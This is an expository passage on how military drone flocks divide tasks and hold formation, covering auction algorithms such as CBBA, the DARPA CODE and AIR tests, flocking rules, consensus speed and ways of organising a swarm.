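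where *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if drone *i* takes task *j* and 0 if it doesn't. No task may go to two drones, and in the simplest version no drone may have two tasks.

Three drones and three places to search are enough to show how this works. The scores are invented.

| Drone | Ridge | Road | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The best assignment sends A to the road, B to the ridge and C to the wood, for a total of 8 + 8 + 3 = 19. Drone A would score higher on the ridge, but B is nearly as good there and much worse on the road. The computer can make that trade because it has all nine scores.

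There are about 479 million ways to assign twelve tasks to twelve drones, one each. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment without trying them all. The number of steps it takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones, so twelve drones need only a few thousand. The problem gets much harder when each drone has to carry out several tasks in a row, because the score then depends on the order of the tasks and the route. No known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case, so software is usually designed to find a good answer instead.

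Central assignment suits the helicopter because Wassmuth and Blair put the flock's large processors on the command aircraft, where they also handle problems too hard for the small drones' computers. But it requires current reports from every drone on its position, fuel and sensors, and it stops working if the helicopter's radio fails.

### Auctions, with and without an auctioneer

An auction requires less reporting. The command aircraft announces the tasks, each drone works out its own scores and sends them as bids, and the command aircraft repeatedly accepts the highest bid left. In the example, A wins the ridge with 9, C wins the road with 5, and B gets the wood with 1. The total is 15 instead of 19 because the command aircraft gives A the ridge without checking whether A could do another task almost as well.

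The auctioneer is still a single point of failure. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes the auctioneer. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), every aircraft keeps its own list of the highest bid it has received for each task and who made it. The aircraft alternate between two phases.

1. Each aircraft builds a bundle of tasks. It adds the task that would raise its own total score most, provided its bid beats the highest one on its list, and repeats this until the bundle is full. The bid is the gain from the extra task, *S*(route with the task) − *S*(route without it).
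2. Each aircraft exchanges lists with those in radio contact and keeps the higher bid for each task. An aircraft that finds itself outbid drops the task, along with every task it added afterwards, since it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would be doing the lost one.

They repeat both phases until nothing changes. If each drone can take only one task, A and B both start by claiming the ridge, bidding 9 and 8, and C claims the road with a bid of 5. After the first exchange, B drops the ridge. Its bid of 3 for the road would lose to C's 5, so it takes the wood. The drones reach the same assignment as they would with an auctioneer, without any drone being in charge.

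Choi and colleagues proved that this process ends with no task assigned twice, and that the total score is at least half of the best possible. The one-half bound is easy to explain when each drone takes one task. The auction misses a pairing from the best assignment only if it has already used that drone or that task in a pairing with at least as high a score. Each pairing it makes can block at most two this way, one through the drone and one through the task, so the best total is at most twice the auction's. In the example, the auction scored 15 out of a possible 19, or 79 per cent.

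The proof depends on several conditions, and combat will break some of them. The lists have to reach everyone, if necessary through other aircraft. In a fixed network where everyone exchanges lists in step, the number of rounds is at most the number of tasks times the number of hops across the network, so twelve tasks and three hops could take 36 rounds. The scores also have to show diminishing returns, meaning that taking on one task never makes another worth more. The armoured vehicle breaks this condition, because guiding a missile is worth nothing unless the helicopter fires one, and the missile is worth much less without guidance. A designer can get round this by treating the shot and the guidance as one task with two roles, but has to think of the combination in advance.

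Choi and colleagues showed that the process still produces an assignment without conflicts when the aircraft have different information about the battlefield, because they compare bids rather than maps. The assignment may be poor, however, because a drone with the wrong position for the ridge may bid too high and win the task from a better placed drone.

Later versions deal with some of the practical problems. Choi and colleagues' proof assumes that all aircraft exchange lists at the same time. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) addresses the case where messages arrive at irregular times. *Consensus-based Robust Decentralized Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Robot Networks* (Di Paola, Naso and Turchiano) splits the procedure into two stages for robots of different kinds, and the first stage ignores any limit on how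 many tasks a robot may hold. A flock with mixed equipment needs a similar method, although in simple cases it is enough to give an aircraft a score of zero for any task it cannot do, so that a drone armed with a pistol, for instance, never wins the task of destroying an armoured vehicle.

The pilot can intervene in the auction by naming a drone. If she tells B to take the ridge, the software can enter a bid for B that no other drone can beat. A then takes the road with 8, and C loses the road and takes the wood with 3. All three drones now have new tasks, and the total rises from 15 to 19. Although this is an improvement, a pilot who sees all three drones turn after she gave an order to one may well think something has gone wrong.

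### Two drones on one ridge

Suppose the auction has assigned A to the ridge, B to the wood and C to the road, and A's radio then fails. B and C stop receiving its messages, but they cannot tell whether the enemy has shot A down or a hill is blocking the signal. After a set time, their software cancels A's claim and the two bid again. B wins the ridge with a bid of 8 and C keeps the road. Neither has room for the wood, so it is left unassigned. A is undamaged and continues to search the ridge, so two drones now have the same task even though each followed the algorithm correctly.

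Whether B should have moved depends on how likely it is that A is gone. If a second search of the ridge adds nothing, the totals are these:

| | B moves to the ridge | B stays at the wood |
|---|---|---|
| A is still searching | 14 | 15 |
| A is lost | 13 | 6 |

By moving, B gains 7 points if A is lost and loses 1 point if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that A is lost, B should move when 7*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one in eight. So for a search, the software can reassign the task after a fairly short silence.

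B should wait longer before taking over an attack, because a duplicate attack could also waste a missile. If the missile were worth 13 points, moving would lose 14 points when A was still there, and B should wait until the probability that A was gone was above two thirds. The two drones might also collide over the target. So a flock probably needs a separate waiting time for each kind of task, and for some attacks it should not reassign the task at all without the commander. When A's radio works again, the software sends B back to the wood without an order, since A's bid of 9 beats B's 8.

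### CODE

DARPA flew aircraft that shared tasks in this general way in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE* describes a design in which the uncrewed aircraft constantly assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions to one supervisor, who approves or rejects them. One decision can therefore cover several aircraft, which reduces the number of questions the supervisor has to answer. The software was also meant to adapt when the group lost members or met unexpected threats.

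DARPA (2016) planned to start with one or two real aircraft among several virtual ones and to work up to six. The virtual aircraft exist only in a computer but share the real ones' mission. In the second phase, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small uncrewed aircraft, at China Lake, California. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software (DARPA, *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2018). The table's figures for China Lake come from GovConWire's *Video Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment CODE Phase 2 Flight Tests*. Those for the two later test series at Yuma, Arizona, come from DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) and DARPA (2019).

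| Tests | Real aircraft | Virtual aircraft | Limits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake, second phase | 2 | 4 | No GPS | Changed formation; found and engaged ground targets |
| Yuma, three weeks in 2018 | Up to 6 | Up to 24 | No GPS and no communications for long periods | Found and engaged planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences |
| Yuma, February 2019 | 6 | Up to 14 | No GPS and no communications at times | Carried out the mission objectives in a series of four runs |

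Six real aircraft are just enough to make a flock, and the 2018 series exceeded the maximum size of a flock if the virtual aircraft count. Virtual aircraft are a fair test of whether the software can divide work among thirty members, but a poor test of the radio links because they have no antennas for a wing to block.

The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. If a group takes five seconds to decide by auction where each aircraft goes, an aircraft flying at 25 metres a second covers 125 metres in that time. At 250 metres a second it covers 1.25 kilometres, and the bids may be out of date before the auction ends.

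DARPA reported that the aircraft kept sharing information and collaborating after they lost live human direction. Some of the links between them presumably still worked, so the flights are better evidence about losing the commander than about the ridge problem. DARPA gave no figures for how often two aircraft went after the same target or how much worse the six would have done separately. CODE showed in 2019 that a small, slow flock could work on a test range, and the Navy's aviation command then took over the software.

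### AIR and the tests of 2025 and 2026

Tasks are harder to divide in air combat. In a fight beyond visual range, one aircraft may switch on its radar while a second stays silent and fires using the first one's data. Each role depends on the other, as with the missile and its guidance, so the guarantee for CBBA doesn't apply. Software trained on simulated fights might find such combinations by itself, but it would have no comparable guarantee.

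DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme aims to solve this problem. It began in November 2022, when DARPA called for proposals for AI that could fight in live, multi-aircraft missions beyond visual range, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). DARPA's *AIR* describes a plan to develop the AI on crewed F-16s and then move it to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

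By the summer of 2026, AIR had reached the first of these steps with one aircraft at a time. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 in Florida, with a pilot aboard who could take back control with a switch. Aerospace America reports that on the first flight the pilot took off, handed control to the software and took it back to land. The programme's new manager, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, told Shephard that the programme plans to move from single aircraft to several (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). So AIR had not yet produced flight evidence on how aircraft divide a fight between them.

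The US Navy had already flown a pair of BQM-177As, small jets that normally serve as targets, under Shield AI's Hivemind software. The flight took place off California on 11 December 2025. *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the jets shared a simulated environment with a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated enemy aircraft. Shield AI (2026) calls the flight the capstone of a campaign of several months, which included Hivemind's first flight on a BQM-177A in August. There are only two ways to assign one opponent to each of two aircraft, so the test was more useful for checking the connections than the allocation.

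Hivemind flew several real CCAs in formation on 26 October 2026, a few weeks after an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight (Comoglio (2026), *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). It also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis (2026), *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft took part or of which type (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). The company called the tactics collaborative, which suggests that the aircraft had different roles, but a script could have fixed those roles before take-off.

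Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* describes the F-22 flight and the formation flight as separate tests. A flock has to combine the two, with a commander giving the group an aim and several aircraft dividing the work among themselves. CODE came closer to that in 2019 with slow aircraft than the CCA programme had by November 2026 with fast ones.

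Shield AI has also flown different kinds of aircraft together. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports a flight in which a V-BAT drone relayed radio messages while Hivemind managed a formation of several Hornet drones and adapted to changes in the mission. The V-BAT was the aircraft equipped to act as a relay, so here too people had largely divided the work in advance.

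### When the command aircraft is lost

Colonel Paul Calhoun, who ran DARPA's programme for launching and recovering drones in flight, argued in Inside Unmanned Systems that a force with a single aircraft has a single point of failure. A flock that depends on one command aircraft still has one. If the enemy destroys the helicopter in Wassmuth and Blair's story, the drones can still use CBBA to divide a search, but they lose the pilot's approval for attacks, the heavy missiles, the large processors and their way home.

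The best successor to the command aircraft is another crewed aircraft. Before take-off, the crews can agree on an order of succession and load it into every drone, so that the second helicopter can take control much as a command centre takes over a wingman. If there is no second helicopter, a drone can become the coordinator. It could collect reports, relay messages and break ties in the auction, but being next on the list should not give it the pilot's power to approve attacks.

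Jamming can also make a working command aircraft appear lost. Five drones might still be in contact with the helicopter while the other seven, behind a ridge, appoint a successor. Computer networks often avoid having two leaders by requiring a majority. Among twelve drones, a successor would need contact with at least seven, counting itself, and two separate groups cannot both have seven. But the helicopter would also have to give up command when it could reach only five drones, and its pilot would be unlikely to accept that while those five still responded to her. It seems safer to allow two coordinators for a while and forbid the new one to order attacks. The worst result is then usually that drones from both groups search the same valley.

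With a preset plan, no drone has to take over command if the command aircraft is lost. CODE's aircraft worked this way when they lost contact. They kept the aim of the mission and adapted to new targets and threats, whereas older drones went back to the last mission someone had programmed. But DARPA tested the loss of the link, not the loss of the commander's aircraft. Losing the helicopter may make the original aim pointless. If nobody is going to land, the drones would be more useful looking for survivors than clearing a landing zone. The plan has to include that case, or the drones will continue the original search.

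Withdrawal is the most cautious choice, but it may be impossible. The drones in the story can keep up with the helicopter at its normal combat speed, but it launched them in or near enemy territory, and they may not have the fuel to fly home alone. They would then need a second helicopter to collect them or a place to land. A flock that always withdraws also gives the enemy a strong reason to target the command aircraft, since one missile then removes thirteen aircraft from the fight. The flock could sensibly continue searching while another commander is within reach and withdraw when a fixed time runs out.

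### Whether anyone has to be aboard

The auction can run without a pilot nearby. In CODE's final tests, the mission team sat in a small operations centre beside the runway. An uncrewed command aircraft could carry the large processors, the radio relay and the heavy missiles, and no crew would die if it were lost.

A person aboard the command aircraft can still see and decide when a jammer has cut the link to the ground. In the helicopter story, the armoured vehicle's crew has already spotted the drone when the pilot approves the attack over a short local network. If she were at a distant base, the request would have to reach her over a longer link, and without it the flock could search but not get permission to fire. An uncrewed command aircraft would work well for reconnaissance and for targets that a person had approved before take-off, but badly for a flock that expects to find new targets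 under jamming.

The person aboard the command aircraft doesn't have to fly it. DARPA's earlier dogfighting programme, ACE, aimed to let a pilot attend to the wider mission while software handled the tactics of both the pilot's own aircraft and the uncrewed ones. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, described this in Inside Unmanned Systems as a change from operating one aircraft to commanding a mission. This change would remove one of the main demands on a fighter pilot's attention, but the flock's commander would still be in the aircraft that the enemy most wants to hit.

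## Local rules that keep a formation together

An auction can assign each drone in a flock a destination, but the drones must also avoid one another on the way and often have to stay together. Having the command aircraft calculate every path would have the same weaknesses as having it assign every task. Flocking rules avoid these weaknesses because each aircraft steers itself in response to its neighbours.

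### Three rules from computer animation

The best-known rules were meant for films. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every path by hand. He programmed each simulated bird with three rules, now usually called separation, alignment and cohesion:

- separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close;
- alignment: match the neighbours' speed and heading;
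- cohesion: steer towards the centre of the neighbours.

Suppose a helicopter releases a dozen drones that follow only one of these rules. With separation alone, they spread out until none has a close neighbour, and then each continues in its own direction. With alignment alone, they soon fly in parallel, but nothing closes the gaps between them. With cohesion alone, they converge and collide. When the drones follow all three rules, separation and cohesion balance at a certain spacing. Alignment preserves that spacing, because drones with the same velocity stay the same distance apart.

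The rules work only if "neighbours" means nearby aircraft. In an early version, every bird steered for the centre of the whole flock, so a widely scattered flock rushed towards a single point. When each bird steers for the centre of its nearby neighbours instead, a bird in the middle is pulled only slightly because it has neighbours on all sides, while one at the edge turns inwards.

The rules can also conflict. Reynolds first averaged the accelerations they required, but a left turn and a right turn could cancel out and leave the bird flying straight at an obstacle. He then limited each bird's total acceleration and allocated it to the rules in order of priority. Suppose a drone can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and separation requires 2, alignment 2 and cohesion 1. Separation is allocated 2, alignment the remaining 1 and cohesion none. This is sensible in an emergency, but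 if enemy fire keeps forcing the drones to dodge, cohesion may be allocated nothing for so long that the group scatters.

### What a shared goal adds

Local cohesion also allows a flock to split. Reynolds welcomed this because real flocks divide around obstacles, but a commander could lose half the formation that way. Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, turned the rules into equations and found that, from most starting positions, more than about ten aircraft break up into separate groups. The forces between aircraft stop at a fixed range, so once two groups are further apart than that, nothing pulls them back together.

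His remedy was to add a shared goal. The acceleration of aircraft *i* becomes

*uᵢ* = spacing term + velocity-matching term + *c*₁(*q*ᵣ − *qᵢ*) + *c*₂(*p*ᵣ − *pᵢ*),

where *qᵢ* and *pᵢ* are the aircraft's position and velocity, and *q*ᵣ and *p*ᵣ are those of an imaginary point that represents the goal. The spacing term combines separation and cohesion. It pushes neighbours apart when they are closer than a chosen distance and pulls them together when they are further apart but still in range. The goal terms work at any distance and do not need neighbours.

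Olfati-Saber proved that a group with this shared goal stays within a limited region and that its aircraft eventually match velocities. The proof treats the formation like a set of masses joined by springs, with friction. It adds up the energy stored in the spacing and in the pull towards the goal, plus the energy of the aircraft's motion relative to the group's centre. The velocity terms can only reduce this total. The pull towards the goal stores more energy as the aircraft spread out, so limiting the energy also limits the spread. If the formation starts with less energy than it takes to press two aircraft together, no two aircraft can collide.

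The guarantee doesn't rule out a split formation, because the region may be large enough for two groups to be out of range of each other. Olfati-Saber conjectured, but did not prove, that the aircraft end up in one connected network. He also assumed that every aircraft has exact, current information and can accelerate in any direction. He tested the rules in simulations of 40 to 150 members.

He concluded that flocks need no leaders, but his algorithm requires every aircraft to know the same goal. Two halves that have lost contact will still fly to the same place if both have the current goal. If the commander changes the goal while only one half can receive the message, the term that steers each aircraft toward its goal will drive the halves apart.

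To handle obstacles, Olfati-Saber added an imaginary neighbour at the nearest point on the obstacle's surface. This neighbour moves along the surface as the aircraft passes and pushes the aircraft away. The method covers flat walls and spheres but leaves out many shapes a low-flying drone would meet, such as a valley with a closed end.

### How fast a formation agrees

The velocity-matching term is an example of a consensus algorithm, a procedure by which the members of a network reach a common value by repeatedly moving towards their neighbours' values. For headings, the basic equation is

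d*θᵢ*/d*t* = *k* Σ (*θⱼ* − *θᵢ*),

where *θᵢ* is the heading of aircraft *i*, the sum runs over its neighbours *j*, and *k* sets how strongly it corrects. Suppose that four aircraft in a line have headings of 0, 10, 20 and 50 degrees, each exchanges data only with those next to it, and *k* is 0.1 per second. The last aircraft differs from its only neighbour by 30 degrees, so it starts to turn back at 3 degrees a second. The third has neighbours at 10 and 50 degrees and turns the other way at 2 degrees a second. Eventually, all four settle on the average, 20 degrees.

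Simple subtraction can overstate the difference between two headings. For example, it gives 340 degrees for headings of 350 and 10 degrees, which are only 20 degrees apart. A common solution is to use sin(*θⱼ* − *θᵢ*), which makes each aircraft turn the short way and, for small differences, nearly equals the difference in radians.

The speed of agreement depends on who exchanges data with whom. The Laplacian matrix records this. Each number on its diagonal counts one aircraft's neighbours, and the other entries are −1 for a pair with a link and 0 for a pair without one. For four aircraft in a ring, it is

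| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the rate at which one pattern of disagreement fades without changing shape. The smallest is always zero and corresponds to complete agreement, which does not change. The second-smallest, *λ*₂, corresponds to the pattern that fades most slowly. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) shows that the total disagreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−*λ*₂*t*) when *k* is 1.

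In the ring, suppose aircraft 1 is 10 degrees to the right of the average, aircraft 3 is 10 degrees to the left, and the other two match it. Aircraft 1 differs from each of its two neighbours by 10 degrees. These differences add up to 20 degrees, twice its own error, so *λ*₂ is 2. If all four aircraft are linked to one another, aircraft 1 also responds to aircraft 3, which differs from it by 20 degrees. The total is then 40 degrees, four times its error, so *λ*₂ is 4.

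If the link between aircraft 1 and 4 fails, the ring becomes a line. In the slowest pattern, the errors now change gradually along the line, at about +24, +10, −10 and −24 degrees. The aircraft at each end has only one neighbour, and their errors differ by 14 degrees, so *λ*₂ is about 14/24, or 0.59.

| Network of four aircraft | Links | *λ*₂ | Time to cut the slowest disagreement to a tenth, with *k* = 0.1 per second |
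|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to one another | 6 | 4 | 6 seconds |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 12 seconds |
| Line | 3 | 0.59 | 39 seconds |

Losing one of the ring's four links slows agreement more than threefold, even though messages can still reach every aircraft. If another link fails, the network splits into two parts, *λ*₂ becomes zero, and the parts may settle on different headings.

The problem gets worse as the formation grows. Olfati-Saber and colleagues calculate that *λ*₂ is only 0.48 for a ring of twenty members, each linked to its four nearest neighbours. They also report that replacing some short links with random long ones can raise *λ*₂ by a factor of more than 1,500 in a network of a thousand members with ten links each. In the air, however, long links need more power and use up shared radio capacity.

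Extra links also make the formation more sensitive to delay. An aircraft that acts on old headings keeps turning after it should have stopped. If all the headings in the equation are *τ* seconds old, a pattern with eigenvalue *λ* grows instead of fading when *kλτ* exceeds π/2. With *k* at 0.1 per second, four aircraft all linked to one another can tolerate a delay of 3.9 seconds. A hundred such aircraft can tolerate only 0.16 seconds, because each adds up ninety-nine corrections. Weaker corrections restore stability, but the aircraft take longer to agree.

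A single aircraft can also mislead the rest. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that if one member never changes its value, all the others gradually adopt it. This could be useful if that aircraft carries the commander's chosen heading. But a drone with a stuck compass has the same effect, and so would an enemy who inserted a false heading into the network. If two aircraft keep to different headings, the group never settles on one. Software could ignore any neighbour that differs sharply from the others, but then it might also ignore the first drone to turn away from a threat.

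### Thirty drones in 2018

Few of these models had been flown outdoors with many drones by 2018, when *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) reported flights of 30 quadcopters. The drones all flew at the same altitude, at 4 to 8 metres a second, in a square area 200 to 260 metres across. Each found its position by satellite and steered itself, using data radioed from nearby drones. The group's earlier flock of up to ten drones, described in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014), had tended to oscillate and could not exceed 4 metres a second.

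Vásárhelyi and colleagues' main improvement was to alignment. They let two drones differ in velocity only by as much as braking could remove before they met. At constant deceleration *a*, a drone can shed about √(2*ar*) of speed over a distance *r*. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a gap of 25 metres allows a difference of 10 metres per second, but a gap of 4 metres allows only 4 metres per second. Drones can therefore move quite freely when far apart but have to match velocities almost exactly when close together.

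The model had eleven settings that affected one another, too many to tune by hand. The team used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the better ones and varies them. They ran it at least three times for each speed. Each run simulated 15,000 ten-minute flights with 100 drones and took a supercomputer two to six days. The algorithm scored each flight from 0 to 1 on six measures, including collisions, speed and how well the drones' velocities matched, and multiplied the scores, so a single very bad score made the overall score low.

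The simulations included noise and a one-second communication delay. Under these conditions, the optimiser's best settings used gentle repulsion that began at long range, although the researchers had expected strong repulsion at short range to work better. These settings also kept the drones close together, which raised the score, but some drones collided in repeated simulations. For the real flights, the researchers increased the repulsion by hand and accepted a looser flock.

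In flights of 10 to 15 minutes, the drones did not collide with each other or enter the virtual obstacles. The average distance to the nearest neighbour varied between 12 and 30 metres, and the smallest distance between about 5 and 15 metres. That was a good result given satellite positioning errors of 2 to 3 metres and gaps in radio contact of around a second, though two drones 5 metres apart with errors in opposite directions would have had almost no margin.

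However, this flock had no cohesion rule. Virtual walls around the area turned the drones back and kept them together, so the flights are good evidence for separation and alignment but provide little evidence about whether the group would have stayed together in open country.

Delay also causes larger errors at higher speeds. At 8 metres a second, a position one second old is wrong by 8 metres, and at 32 metres a second it is wrong by 32. When Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated 100 drones at 32 metres a second, they had to increase the radio range from 80 to 320 metres and widen the area to a kilometre. Even so, the simulations averaged 3.5 collisions each. The collisions disappeared when they cut the delay below one second and kept the range above 240 metres.

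Thirty drones was a record at the time for this kind of outdoor flight. Drone shows had already used more than a thousand aircraft, but on programmed paths or under central control. Vásárhelyi and colleagues could not properly assess the US military's 103 Perdix drones, because nothing public explained how the drones avoided collisions. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test in which members of the same team flew 100 drones. That test was about traffic, though, in which each drone has its own destination and only needs to keep clear of the others.

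### Field results of 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments use smaller groups to study what holds a flock together. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues flew ten small Bebop 2 quadcopters outdoors. Each responded to only two influential neighbours, and the researchers adjusted two settings, one for alignment and one for attraction.

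When alignment was weak, the drones stayed in a loose cloud and flew in different directions, but when it was strong, they flew as a school on nearly the same heading. The transition between the two was sharp, and near it small disturbances had large effects, so the group responded quickly to an intruding drone. The flock turned or spread out as the intruder approached and returned to a common heading within seconds. The group fell apart if attraction and alignment were both too weak, and could start to oscillate if they were too strong.

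A commander might therefore want strong alignment for a steady transit and weaker alignment near a threat. But the right value is hard to know in advance. The flock was most responsive at alignment settings of 0.1 to 0.2 in the outdoor flights, compared with 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the difference to their simplified model of the drone. They also found in simulation that twenty drones needed roughly twice the alignment setting of ten to fly in equally good order. So settings that suit ten drones may not suit twenty, even though each drone's work barely grows with the formation. A flock that loses half its members could also be left with the wrong settings.

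*Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) measures separation, alignment and cohesion on small Crazyflie quadcopters that fly in groups of different sizes and change formation in flight. The reported results cover only steady flight, not take-off, landing or the initial positioning of the drones. This makes the measurements cleaner but excludes some of the moments when a formation is most likely to have trouble.

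Satellite positioning is the weak point of many outdoor flocks. If every drone's position is wrong by 50 metres in the same direction, the calculated distances between drones are still correct, so the flock holds together but goes to the wrong place. If only one drone reports a position 50 metres from its real one, its neighbours avoid the reported position and may steer into the actual aircraft.

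Sensors that measure neighbours directly avoid the second problem. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) tested three hovering drones that all stopped using satellite positioning at the same moment and relied on motion sensors and measurements of each other's relative positions. They drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres a second, but kept their formation and did not collide. So a group can stay together without an accurate estimate of its location. That drift would matter little over open sea but could cause a crash in a narrow valley. The test also used only three drones, and losing a position signal is easier to handle than receiving a false one that looks plausible.

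Learned methods are intended to remove the radio as well. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If neighbours are visible, lidar should reduce the danger from late or false messages. But it cannot detect anything behind a hill, and a drone that steers only by its own sensors cannot be told by a distant member that the goal has changed.

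### From quadcopters to jets

The thirty-drone and ten-drone flocks were both made up of quadcopters, which can stop in mid-air, fly sideways and turn on the spot, while a jet has to keep moving forward. Reynolds limited his simulated birds' acceleration and maximum speed, but their minimum speed was zero unless the animator changed it. Vásárhelyi and colleagues warn that applying their results safely to other vehicles requires a deep understanding of the system and a lot of experience.

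A one-second delay produces an error of 200 metres at 200 metres a second, compared with 8 metres at 8 metres a second. The wingman in the earlier patrol example, with its turning radius of about 2.4 kilometres, needs 37 seconds to reverse course. At the same deceleration, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so it is 625 times as long at 200 metres a second as at 8. Jets can turn harder than small drones, which reduces the difference, but they cannot stop in mid-air.

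This makes some of the rules unsafe in their usual form. Reynolds noticed that a repelling force from an obstacle straight ahead slows a bird without turning it. Olfati-Saber's imaginary neighbour has the same flaw if an aircraft flies straight at a wall, so a quadcopter would stop but a jet would hit the wall. Reynolds preferred to aim the bird just past the obstacle's edge, which suits a jet better if it starts turning early enough.

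Cohesion is also slow for jets. A straggler that can fly only 20 metres a second faster than the group needs 100 seconds to close a gap of 2 kilometres. A turn can disrupt the formation even if every aircraft stays aligned. Suppose two jets, side by side and a kilometre apart, turn around the same centre. If the inner one flies at 200 metres a second with a radius of 2.4 kilometres, the outer one has to fly at about 283 metres a second to stay beside it. Fighter pilots often avoid this by crossing over and swapping sides, which none of the three rules includes.

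Research on smaller fixed-wing aircraft, cited by Verdoucq and colleagues, supports this caution. It found that a flock can break up abruptly if its designers do not tune radio range and maximum turning rate together. An aircraft that turns slowly needs to receive data on a neighbour's turn from further away, so a jammer that shortens the radio range may break up the group without cutting every link.

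Giving each aircraft its own height reduces the danger. Vásárhelyi and colleagues cite an earlier flight of 50 fixed-wing drones at different altitudes, with no explicit method of avoiding collisions. This simple approach works as long as every aircraft stays level. But with 150 metres between levels, 50 aircraft would fill a layer more than 7 kilometres deep, and any aircraft diving away from a missile would pass through the heights assigned to those below it.

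## Commanding a swarm as a whole

Flocking rules can hold a hundred drones together, but they don't give the drones a task. A commander who spent ten seconds ordering each drone would need nearly 17 minutes to order all hundred. Swarm commanders therefore rely on aggregate commands, which set a property of the whole formation, and software turns each command into movements for individual drones.

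### Large numbers without a swarm

The drones in a light show only follow programmed paths or commands from a central computer. If one fails, its place in the picture stays dark because the others have no instruction to fill it.

Attack drones launched in a salvo may not coordinate at all. If 100 drones each pick one of 50 vehicles at random, on average six or seven vehicles escape because no drone picks them, while about as many are picked by four or more. If the drones compared their choices, they could assign two to every vehicle and reassign targets after losses.

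An essay in War on the Rocks contrasts a "Red" force, whose drones organise themselves even when jamming cuts off their human operators, with a "Blue" force, in which one person operates many drones or the drones follow a leader. By the essay's standard, only Red has a swarm, because Blue's drones cannot all adapt at once when the situation changes. The Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, on 8 January 2026, would not qualify either. In that experiment, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, a person designated three simulated tanks as targets, and a "brain" drone then led three expendable drones against them.

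For Wassmuth and Blair, a formation becomes a swarm when its commander can no longer follow the members individually. Engineers usually define a swarm by how its members coordinate. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) defines it as robots that coordinate through local rules, so that the group's behaviour emerges without anyone specifying it. A hundred drones taking instructions from one computer could be a swarm by the first definition but not by the second.

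### Four ways to organise a swarm

Paul Scharre, an analyst and former US Army Ranger, compared four ways to organise a swarm in *Commanding the Swarm*, an article for War on the Rocks. It followed his longer think-tank study, *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014). The table lists his four models and adds some practical drawbacks.

| Organisation | How drones get their tasks | Main advantage | Main cost |
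|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One computer collects all the data and assigns each task | Finds a good plan quickly | Needs a lot of radio capacity, and a detailed plan can fail when events move fast |
| Hierarchical | Squad leaders direct small groups and take orders from higher leaders | Puts some decisions closer to the fight | The loss of a leader leaves its squad without direction until another takes over |
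| Consensus | Drones vote or bid among themselves | Works with limited radio capacity | Agreement takes several rounds of messages |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to what its neighbours do, or to marks they leave | Can work without radio | May take a long time to find the best solution, and is hard to predict |

A hierarchy grows easily. If each leader directs ten others, two levels cover 100 drones and three cover 1,000. But each level adds a delay and another link that can fail.

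Scharre illustrates the strength of loose organisation with the Normandy landings of 1944, when the airdrop scattered Allied paratroopers and wrecked their detailed plans. The paratroopers formed many small groups that acted on simple guidance, and the Germans found it nearly impossible to counter them. But unlike a drone that reacts only to its neighbours, a paratrooper could recognise a bridge worth holding even if nobody had mentioned it.

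Scharre also argues that an enemy cannot hijack a whole decentralised swarm, since it has no central controller to seize. That claim is too strong for a swarm whose drones agree on a heading by averaging, because a single false drone could steer the rest off course. He is right that drones that coordinate by watching each other are immune to radio jamming, but smoke or fog could disrupt their coordination by blocking their cameras.

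His preferred swarm would use central planning when it had enough radio capacity and switch to local decisions when it did not. This is a sensible way to coordinate the drones, but it makes the commander's job harder because the same order could produce different behaviour depending on which links were working.
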